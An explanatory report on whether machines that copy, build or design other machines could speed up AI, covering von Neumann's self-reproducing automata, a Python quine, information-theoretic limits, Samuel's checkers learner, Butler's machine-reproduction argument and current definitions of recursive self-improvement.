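# Self-Replicating and Self-Improving Computers: Would Machines Designing Machines Speed Up AI?

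## What does it mean for a computer to improve or reproduce itself?

A self-replicating machine produces a working copy of itself that can also copy itself. A self-improving machine makes itself better at some task or produces a successor that is better at it. Partial versions of both exist. Computer viruses copy themselves between computers, robots work in factories that make robots, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their current models to write much of the code behind the next ones.

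People make two claims about such machines. The first is that if computers can program and build other computers, and test new routines without waiting for people, the search for machine intelligence should go faster, perhaps more so with each generation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave the current form of this argument, which is that the work of improving AI speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI operates so much faster than people do. The second claim is that machines that make other machines have reproduced, and that the new machines are in some sense their offspring. Reproduction means making new individuals that inherit traits from their makers, and people dispute what else it requires. Either claim could be true without the other. A factory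 staffed by robots could build identical robots for a century with no gain in intelligence, and a program could help its engineers write a far better program that nobody would call its offspring.

Both ideas have a long history. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machine reproduction in 1863 and 1872. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes how the mathematician John von Neumann set out the logic of a machine that could build any machine, including itself, from a description in 1948 and 1949. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested educating a simple "child" machine. In 1958, Richard Friedberg had a computer search for working programs by trying random changes, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design even better ones.

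### Copying, building, designing, improving

People discussing self-replicating and self-improving computers tend to conflate four abilities: copying a program, building a machine, designing a different machine, and designing a better one. A system can have any of the first three without having the next.

A phone copies programs when it restores its apps from a backup. The restored app works as well as the original, and copying it doesn't require understanding how it works. But the copy is only a pattern in memory. It runs because someone had already manufactured a phone, and copying apps doesn't produce another one.

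Building a machine takes materials, energy and machinery. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou that it advertises as robots building robots. The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* reports that UBTECH's own robots unload, stack and carry materials there, that robotic arms and other equipment are used for final assembly, and that the line can complete a robot every ten minutes. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) adds that people still work in the plant and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do unaided. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC was using robots to help build robots before UBTECH's plant opened. According to the IFR, the robotics industry's international federation, FANUC was making around 8,000 robots a month in such factories when it completed its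 750,000th. Carrying materials to an assembly station doesn't require the ability to design a robot, and the owners of such a plant choose which model it makes.

A system needs only a way to vary the parts to design a different machine. A program of a few lines can pick a processor, a memory size and a disk at random from a computer shop's catalogue and print a specification that nobody has ordered. Many of the resulting machines would be worse than the shop's standard models, and some would not start, but the program has no way to identify which.

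The catalogue program lacks an evaluator, which is the test or score used to choose which candidates to keep in a search. If it had a price limit and a speed test, and kept the fastest machine it had found so far, it would design better computers in a small way, but its method of designing them would not improve.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a more demanding exercise of the same kind with every release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the test, in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. People chose the goal and wrote the checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how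 inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as the gain in a real training run.

*From Idea to Reality* draws slightly different distinctions, separating machines that only copy themselves from machines whose copies can vary in heritable ways, and so evolve. It also sets apart machines that can manufacture other things as well. Economists have another reason to distinguish building from designing. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), argue that fully automating production, so that machines can self-replicate, would dramatically raise economic growth on its own. They argue that automating research, so that machines can self-improve, would hasten this change but might not cause it alone.

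### The parts of an AI system

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Operators of some early electronic computers set those instructions with cables and switches. A stored-program computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory, which it can read and write. ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951* describes the Manchester Baby as the first general-purpose computer of this kind. Because programs are stored as data, a program can copy, inspect or overwrite other programs or itself. In a 1947 London lecture quoted in *The Universal Turing Machine*, before the Baby ran, Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that "letting the machine alter its own instructions" would provide the mechanism.

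The instructions that people write determine only part of how a present-day AI system behaves. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The pattern of layers and connections is called the architecture. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the word being processed.

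An ordinary program, the training code, feeds data to the network and adjusts the weights. Each execution of this program is a training run. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the network a broad base of information. Post-training then refines it with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. The result is a model. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), which consists of the tools, memory, standing instructions and control code that let it take an action, observe the result and act again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classes a model as an agent when it runs in such a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs only once.

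A machine could change every one of these parts, by different routes and at very different cost.

| Part | What it is | How a machine could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The arrangement of the network's layers and connections | Propose variants, train small versions and compare them |
| Training code | The program that carries out training | Rewrite it like any other software |
| Data | The examples from which the network learns | Filter old examples or generate new ones |
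| Weights | The learned numbers that determine behaviour | Run further training, including brief updates during use |
| Scaffold | The ordinary code and text around the model | Edit it directly |
| Chips | The hardware that does the calculating | Propose designs, which a factory must then make |

The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to change, because the agent can read and edit it like any other file. Chen and colleagues treat such edits as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself. Weights are harder to edit directly because a large model has billions of them, none labeled with what it does, so the practical way to change them is more training. A new architecture usually requires a new network with new weights, so designing one improves a successor rather than the system that designed it.

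All of this consumes compute, the amount of calculation available for training models, running them or testing ideas. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), on AI agents that search for alternatives to the transformer's attention mechanism, shows how the accounting works. The search gives each candidate architecture the same budget, and the training it receives follows from a division:

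training tokens = compute budget ÷ operations per token

A token is a word or a piece of one. The small reference model needs about 1.04 billion operations per token, so the budget of about 1.56 × 10¹⁹ operations is enough for 15 billion tokens. A candidate that needs twice as many operations per token trains on half as much text. A design that needs few operations may still run slowly on real chips, so the search also sets a time limit. A candidate must complete each quarter of its training within 1.2 times the time the baseline took.

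Better methods can substitute for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. In its example, the training compute needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, cites figures from three to 60. The estimate depends heavily on which capability is being matched. Predicting text as well as GPT-2 is a narrow target, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would include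 performance on practical tasks and account for methods that help large models more than small ones.

### When self-improvement counts as recursive

Writers roughly agree that self-improvement is recursive when each gain helps to produce the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. By July 2026 its meanings had diverged enough that two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted them into three categories.

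On the loosest reading, recursive self-improvement happens whenever a model's abilities help make better models. METR's researchers attribute this reading to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By this standard recursive self-improvement is not new, but the standard excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement, as good steel does when it is made into better tools for making steel.

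Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, sets three much more demanding conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The loop must be closed, with models that keep producing new models; each model must yield a bigger improvement than the one before; and friction must not reduce the gains as the process continues. METR's researchers read this as requiring faster-than-exponential growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at equal intervals, such as every year. Under faster growth the intervals shrink, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. Lambert doubts that AI development will meet his conditions, which is why he calls the process "lossy".

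In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involvement, and they write that no such system exists yet. Clark used the term more broadly in a newsletter from the same month, June 2026, which is included in Cunningham's collection. There he calls this the "maximalist" version and describes a "more prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity.

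Strength and autonomy are separate properties. A laboratory run entirely by AI might find each improvement harder than the last and slow down drastically, while a laboratory full of people with ever better tools might keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues raise the first possibility in response to writers who treat full automation of research as sufficient for runaway progress. Chen and colleagues grade autonomy by who validates a change. In the lowest grade, a person reviews every change. In the middle grade, automatic tests judge changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the highest, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall in the middle grade.

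The word "self" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls self-improvement "easy" when AI systems replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AI, and "hard" when a system rebuilds itself to run or learn more efficiently while keeping the same memories and goals. Most of what laboratories now describe is the easy kind, in which one model contributes to the next.

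From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, which is the most workable. Each gain helps to produce the next, however strong the loop is and however many people remain in it. Cunningham and colleagues have a more exact term for the strong claim, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, a stricter meaning than Good's. They measure the strength of a loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, so if models that were one per cent more capable made algorithmic progress half a per cent faster, the elasticity of that link would be 0.5. METR's researchers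 regard this link as the most uncertain in the loop.

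## Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), John von Neumann argued that a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it and rules for building it, so the maker should be more complex than the product. Yet organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and today's organisms descend from far simpler ones. Von Neumann remarked that each conclusion feels obvious while one is thinking about it, although the two contradict each other. He tried to resolve the conflict by designing, on paper, a machine that could copy itself and have descendants that did more than it could.

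### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann's design starts from about a dozen simple kinds of parts, including switches, girders, "muscles" that move other parts, and elements that weld, cut or sense. If the parts were as capable as whole organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were single atoms, the problem would become one of physics and chemistry. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), his editor, Arthur Burks, pictures an endless supply of the parts drifting on the surface of a lake. A machine floating among them stores information on a chain of girders, where an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and its absence stands for 0.

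The machine has three working components and a description:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts, using up the description as it goes. This is von Neumann's universal constructor.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on what is written there.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right times, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.
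- The description, written φ(A+B+C), specifies how to build all three components.

If M stands for A+B+C, one round of reproduction goes as follows.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | M, holding φ(M) |
| C switches on B, which turns the description into three copies | M, holding three copies of φ(M) |
| C switches on A, which builds a second M and uses up one copy | Two Ms and two copies of φ(M) |
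| C attaches one copy to the new machine and releases it | Two Ms, each holding φ(M) |

In the original lecture, B makes only two copies of the description, which leaves the parent without one and unable to reproduce again. Burks pointed out that a third copy solves this, and *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2024) presents the scheme with three copies.

The copier prevents an infinite regress. Without it, the description would have to specify everything in the offspring, including the offspring's own description, which would have to include another description, and so on without end. Von Neumann met the same difficulty as a problem of size when he worked out a version on a grid of square cells. A machine filling a rectangle of N cells needed a description at least 2N + 12 cells long, so the description could not fit inside the machine it described.

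His solution was to use the description twice. A follows it as instructions to build A+B+C, and B copies it without interpreting it. The description doesn't have to include a description of itself, because B gives the new machine its copy. B can also stay the same size however long the description is, just as a photocopier needs no extra parts to copy a longer book.

Von Neumann had B use a description instead of copying the machine directly because a description stays the same while it is being read. Inspecting a machine means prodding its parts and observing how they respond, and a working machine might react by changing.

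Living cells turned out to be organised in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, match A to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, B to the enzymes that copy DNA, C to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA itself. They add that the match is incomplete because cells are more complex than the scheme. Von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted by Rocha, contrasts it with Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 book *What is Life?*, which described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. Brenner objects that a chromosome holds only the plan.

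### A program that prints itself

The same trick works in software. A self-printing program, which programmers call a quine after the philosopher W. V. Quine, outputs its own text without opening the file that contains it. Here is one in the language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. The second line prints that text after inserting a copy of it into itself. `%r` marks where the copy goes and puts quotation marks around it, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single percent sign. The output is the same two lines as the program.

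The stored text plays the same role as von Neumann's description, and the program uses it twice. It serves as a template that supplies `s =` and the whole second line, and the program also inserts it unchanged, as data, into the gap at `%r`. Simply putting the program's full text inside a print command fails, because that text would have to include the print command and everything inside it.

Now add an instruction to the stored text but nowhere else:

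```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nprint(6 * 7)'
print(s % s)
```

This program never multiplies anything, but it prints a three-line program whose third line is `print(6 * 7)`. When that offspring runs, it prints the same three lines its parent printed, which are its own code, and then the number 42.

### Offspring that do more than their parents

Von Neumann applied the same idea to his machine. Let D be any further machine, such as a calculator. A parent made only of A, B and C, but given the longer description φ(A+B+C+D), will build offspring that consist of A+B+C+D and carry the longer description. The offspring will therefore have D and pass it on to their own offspring.

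The description can also change by accident. Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. A change to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change to the description of A, B or C leaves the parent working but makes the offspring sterile. A change to the description of D gives the offspring and their descendants a modified machine, D′. Most random changes are therefore harmful, but some are harmless and heritable, as with genetic mutations.

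Only changes to the description are inherited, as Rocha stresses. In the three-line offspring of the Python program, changing the final line to `print(6 * 8)` makes that program print 48, but its offspring still print 42 because the stored text still contains a 7. If the 7 in the stored text is changed to an 8 instead, the program still prints 42 and its offspring print 48.

Besides accidental changes to a machine's description, von Neumann considered devices inside the machine that would rewrite parts of the description in response to the machine's experience. Its offspring would then inherit those changes. He also noted that machines reproducing in the same space would come into conflict, which might allow natural selection to act on them. He developed neither idea and thought both needed much more analysis.

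### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that both intuitions are right, but for machines of different sizes. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make things simpler than itself, while a larger one can make machines as complex as itself or more so. The process can then become "explosive", with each generation more capable than the last. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines built from his dozen or two kinds of simple part.

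This was a conjecture, and von Neumann acknowledged that he had no definition of complexity he trusted. He meant how difficult and involved an object's operations are, rather than how intricate its structure is, but he could measure only the number of parts, which depends on the parts one starts with. The two-line Python program can reproduce with seemingly far fewer parts than any threshold of millions because Python and the computer running it already perform nearly all the operations needed. Von Neumann had warned that someone who chooses parts that are too large will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it".

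Copying is also possible below the threshold. Growing crystals repeat their own structure with very little machinery, but von Neumann excluded them by requiring that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations. There is a separate dispute about whether that is the right test of reproduction.

Barry McMullin, who works on artificial life, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann's real problem was how complexity could grow, and that commentators had often missed what his design achieved because they treated it as a recipe for self-copying. A universal constructor is "absurdly overkill" for self-copying, he wrote in a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle. The design solves the problem of growing complexity by letting machines with very different abilities share one constructor, copier and controller and differ only in their descriptions.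 Changes to the description can then lead from a simple machine to a complicated one through intermediates that all reproduce.

That shows only that an increase in complexity is possible. A real population of such machines would become more complex only if the more complex ones survived and reproduced better than their rivals. Von Neumann only partly answered the question of evolution, because he had no clear definition of the "efficiency" that was supposed to increase. McMullin also points out that "universal" depends on context. A universal constructor can build every machine in a certain set, but someone still has to check that the set includes the constructor itself. Von Neumann avoided this difficulty by considering only machines that stay inactive until construction is finished, but an engineer working with real materials would have to deal with it.

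Some critics object that the design is too fragile to be a model of life, since one wrong element can ruin it. Rocha replies that the fragility comes from the computer versions, not from the scheme of constructor, copier, controller and description. The genetic code has redundancy, with 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids, and an artificial version could have it too. The reply is logically fair, but someone would have to design and test the redundancy, which von Neumann didn't do.

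He did not finish the detailed design either. He stopped work on the manuscript around 1953, before completing the memory unit, and Burks corrected the manuscript's errors and showed how to finish it. On the advice of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann had replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A single machine with its description would have taken up about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the first implementation, by Umberto Pesavento, appeared in 1995 and simplified the design in some respects. *From Idea to Reality* also notes that von Neumann's theory left out fuel and energy, and that the machine could not repair itself.

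### Can a program output more information than it contains?

Information theory makes the old intuition more exact. If a program cannot output more information than went into it, a machine that designs other machines can only rearrange what its makers gave it.

There is a theorem behind this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,

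K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant that doesn't depend on x. The reason is simple. One way to produce the output is to write down the shortest program for x, then the shortest program for f, and add a few instructions for running one on the result of the other. The shortest description of the output can't be longer than that. A program of 10,000 bits with no input therefore can't print anything whose complexity is much more than 10,000 bits.

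Von Neumann's machine stays within the bound. When a parent without a calculator builds offspring with one, the calculator's full specification is already in the parent's description, which someone had to write or chance had to supply. Von Neumann himself said that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. The offspring can do more than their parent, but the parent and its description together already hold all the information in the offspring.

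The theorem is correct, but it limits only Kolmogorov complexity, which is a poor measure of ability. A page of random letters has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a page of working code of the same length, because the code has patterns that allow a shorter description. A better machine could easily have a shorter description than the machine that designed it.

The bound also counts the input, and a computer can easily get complex input by reading random bits. There are so few short programs that at most one in 2^c strings of a given length has a description at least c bits shorter than the string. If a computer prints 1,000 random bits, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter could produce the same string is below one in a million. A tiny program with a source of randomness can therefore output strings far more complex than itself. Nearly all of them will be useless, so something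 has to test them and keep the good ones. Random search works this way, and so do the mutations in von Neumann's scheme.

Information can come in from the world as well. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply a related theorem, the data-processing inequality, to AI systems that try to improve themselves. Suppose X is the weather, Y is a set of thermometer readings and Z is whatever a computer calculates from the readings. Then

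I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. No calculation can tell the computer more about the weather than the readings contain. But the computer can take another reading. Zenil and colleagues separate independence from people from independence from evidence. A machine that runs experiments, reads instruments and submits its conjectures to a proof checker may need very little human help while still receiving correction from outside its own model.

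They think the objection still has force against a closed loop. If a model generates text and its successor learns only to reproduce that text, perfect training yields the same model again. Imperfect training yields a different model, but nothing ensures that it is better. If the same family of models also judges the results, a rising score may show only that the models agree with one another more. The objection doesn't apply to a system with an independent test, such as a game it can win or lose.

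Even a closed system can gain from long computation, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program might try every possible text in order and stop at the first one that passes some test. Its output has a short description, the search procedure plus the test, however remarkable the output is and however long the search takes. By this measure, someone who knows the rules of checkers already has all the information in a perfect strategy, but they would still have to compute the strategy before they could use it. Arthur Samuel, an early researcher in machine learning, estimated that following every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and that a machine examining three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries.

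Finzi and colleagues make the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It received the rules but no human games. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. They argue that the standard measures don't capture what the network gained because those measures are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power.

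Their alternative, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. For a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and makes this total as small as possible:

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

Epiplexity is the length of the best such program, and the number of remaining bits measures how much of the data looks random to that observer. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, both quantities can grow when a fixed procedure processes the data.

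To test this, Finzi and colleagues used three simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The models quickly learned to predict the results of rule 15, which are repetitive. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results they couldn't distinguish from noise. On rule 54 they kept improving with more compute, and the measured epiplexity was high. The rules are about equally short and the datasets took the same amount of calculation, but only rule 54 produced much structure for the models to learn. So computation can create usable structure, but it doesn't always. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness either, because its definition doesn't refer to any particular task.

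### Lovelace's objection and Samuel's checkers program

Ada Lovelace raised an older form of the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, a programmer who understood the instructions would also know all their results. Turing also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree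 that Lovelace's remark about Babbage's engine did not rule out a machine that could learn.

Samuel provided a working example nine years later. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that in eight or ten hours of play, a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

The program, which ran on an IBM 704, looked several moves ahead and scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of board features, such as control of the centre. It then worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Samuel supplied 38 features in addition to the difference in pieces. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

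The program learned by comparing its score for the current position with the score from looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the original had been too low, and the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour; if it gave a lower score, the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted against it. When a feature repeatedly proved the least useful, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the front.

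Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game while Beta kept its own fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program tried to push it out of a dead end by setting its most important weight to zero.

In the first series of 28 games, the program played extremely poorly for seven games and improved steadily over the next seven. Fairly good amateurs who played it during the third group of seven called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. It still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel judged its progress from opponents' opinions, games between Alpha and Beta, and comparisons with expert moves. He gives no scores from a match between himself and the program, so the evidence that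 it learned is better than the evidence for exactly how far it surpassed him.

Lovelace's remark is still true of this program in one sense, since Samuel ordered it to learn and it did. But he didn't know which weights would work, and the program found them. The extra skill came from hours of computation with rules and a learning procedure he had already written down, and no theorem about information rules this out.

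Samuel also had to keep the program from learning a useless way to score positions. The program checked its scores against other scores it had computed, so they would have agreed perfectly if they had depended only on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on the difference in pieces, which also defined the goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

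The program also couldn't invent its own features. Samuel wanted it to, but had found no satisfactory way to make that happen. Expert players seemed to use some ideas that he had tried and failed to define, so these were missing from the list of features, and the program couldn't add them itself.

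## Do machines that build machines reproduce?

Von Neumann's test for reproduction was whether a machine could pass on mutations. Samuel Butler had proposed a much easier test in 1872. He counted a system as reproductive if it regularly produces machines, even if people help it and the products look nothing like their maker. Victorian engine works and UBTECH's robot factory would both pass. Most later tests are stricter, although biologists and philosophers still disagree about what reproduction requires even in plants and viruses.

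### Butler's argument

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he took up the subject, a few years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The American botanist Asa Gray had already connected machines with evolution in 1860, when he imagined a boat giving rise to other boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as perhaps the first published comparison between the evolution of species and that of technology. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that the novel began as a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". The novel describes a country whose people destroyed much of their machinery after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which Butler quotes at length.

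The treatise in *Erewhon* arrives at reproduction through an argument about consciousness. Anyone who accepts evolution, and who thinks plants and crystals are unconscious, must accept that conscious people descended from unconscious things. Conscious machines might then descend from today's unconscious ones, unless machines lack something that descent requires, most obviously a reproductive system. The treatise insists that this lack is "only apparent".

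He grants that machines cannot marry and that two steam engines will never have young. But he argues that plants and animals reproduce in very different ways, so a new class of living things might have its own way too. His only requirement for reproduction is that machines systematically produce other machines, and he points out that machines had helped to make nearly every machine of his day.

One could object that machines reproduce only because people make them do so. He answers that red clover sets seed only with the help of the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system. People also begin with sperm, which he describes as tiny separate creatures that know nothing of the person they help to produce. In the same way, people could be part of the machines' reproductive system.

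A harder objection is that machines don't produce their own kind. A machine makes thimbles, but thimbles don't make that machine or other thimbles. The author replies that very few creatures produce their own kind directly. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and only then another butterfly. Most ants never breed, so perhaps only certain classes of machine are fertile.

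No steam engine has ever built another steam engine, but he argues that people mistake a complicated machine for a single individual when it is more like a city. Each part has its own "breeders", machines that make only that part, and he calls it unscientific to assume that reproduction must start from a single centre. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) raise a modern version of this possibility, in which a group of different machines could together build a copy of every machine in the group.

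The treatise says that machines have only the beginnings of a true reproductive system and that the parallel with animals will probably never be exact. But the writer is frightened by how quickly machines are changing.

In a letter to Darwin, archived as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler wrote that readers had wrongly taken the chapter as mockery of the *Origin*. He had only wanted to show how someone could defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. The letter is a good reason not to cite him as a believer in machine offspring, but it doesn't identify which steps of the chapter's argument fail.

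### Objections to Butler

In *Erewhon*, another Erewhonian writer replies to the treatise by arguing that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so that a spade lengthens the forearm of the man who digs with it. On this view, a workshop that makes a new spade has extended a human body, and no machine has reproduced. The reply grew out of a second newspaper article, which Butler described in the preface to *Erewhon* as treating machines "from a different point of view". He developed the idea further, and it led to the theory in his 1877 book *Life and Habit*.

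Biologists also have trouble separating growth from reproduction. A grove of quaking aspens may have thousands of trunks growing from one root system, and some botanists count the whole grove as one individual. The biologist Daniel Janzen went further and treated all the genetically identical dandelions descended from one seed as a single scattered organism. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that if reproduction required genetic novelty, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not count as reproducing. Bacteria plainly evolve, so reproduction in the evolutionary sense can't depend on novelty. It requires things that one can count separately and some way to tell which came from which. Two identical spades meet the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet because neither spade came from the other.

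Godfrey-Smith begins with something close to the everyday idea of reproduction, in which particular individuals are mainly responsible for producing a new individual of broadly the same kind. The requirement that it be the same kind separates offspring from waste and artifacts, so it seems to exclude Butler's thimbles. But Godfrey-Smith finds that many organisms fit this condition poorly. In many ferns, the leafy plant releases spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, which produce the next leafy generation. Each plant therefore resembles its grandparents rather than its parents.

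Butler was right that a maker may differ from what it makes. His butterfly is a good example because its eggs eventually become butterflies. His argument is much stronger for a lathe, which can make screws and shafts for another lathe, than for a machine that presses thimbles, which play no part in making another such machine.

The comparison with clover has a different weakness. A bee carries pollen from plant to plant, but the clover's genes are in the pollen and the seed, so a plant's seeds can inherit its quirks whichever bee visits. In an engine works, the design is in the drawings and in the engineers' heads. If the steam engine driving the works has a badly shaped valve, the next engine built there will still have a good one, because the workers follow the drawing. The clover example shows that a reproducing thing may need help from another species, but it doesn't show that the old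 engine is the new one's parent. It makes more sense to say that the drawing has descendants, since engineers copy drawings, alter them and copy the altered versions.

### What else reproduction might require

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that Dawkins wanted a more general word for things that behave like genes. In his account, successful replicators multiply, copy accurately and form long-lasting lines of copies. An organism isn't a replicator in this sense, partly because, like von Neumann's machines, it generally can't pass on changes to its body. The philosopher David Hull paired replicators, such as a rabbit's genes, with "interactors", such as the rabbit itself. An interactor interacts as a whole with its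 environment, which affects which replicators become more common.

A replicator may need a lot of help to be copied. DNA left on a glass slide doesn't copy itself, and a cell needs complicated machinery to copy it. But under Dawkins's definition alone, any page that someone photocopies is a replicator. The philosopher Kim Sterelny and colleagues therefore require a chain in which copies produce further copies. For evolution, what matters is whether a change in one copy appears in the copies made from it.

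Copying doesn't have to be exact. The *Encyclopedia* illustrates this with individuals of two sizes, 0.75 and 1. Each small parent has three offspring, with sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Each large parent has four, with sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. If the two types start in equal numbers, the average parent has a size of 0.875, and the average among the offspring is

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.879

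If both types had left equal numbers of offspring, the average would have stayed at 0.875. The small rise is therefore entirely due to selection, even though offspring resemble their parents only slightly. Variation, differences in reproductive success and some inheritance are enough to produce such a change.

Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, argues that reproduction requires material overlap, meaning that some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent. Half of a torn painting meets this requirement, but a photocopy doesn't because it shares only the original's pattern. Since half a loaf of bread also meets it, Griesemer adds that the parts must enable the offspring to develop. He defines development, at a minimum, as acquiring the capacity to reproduce.

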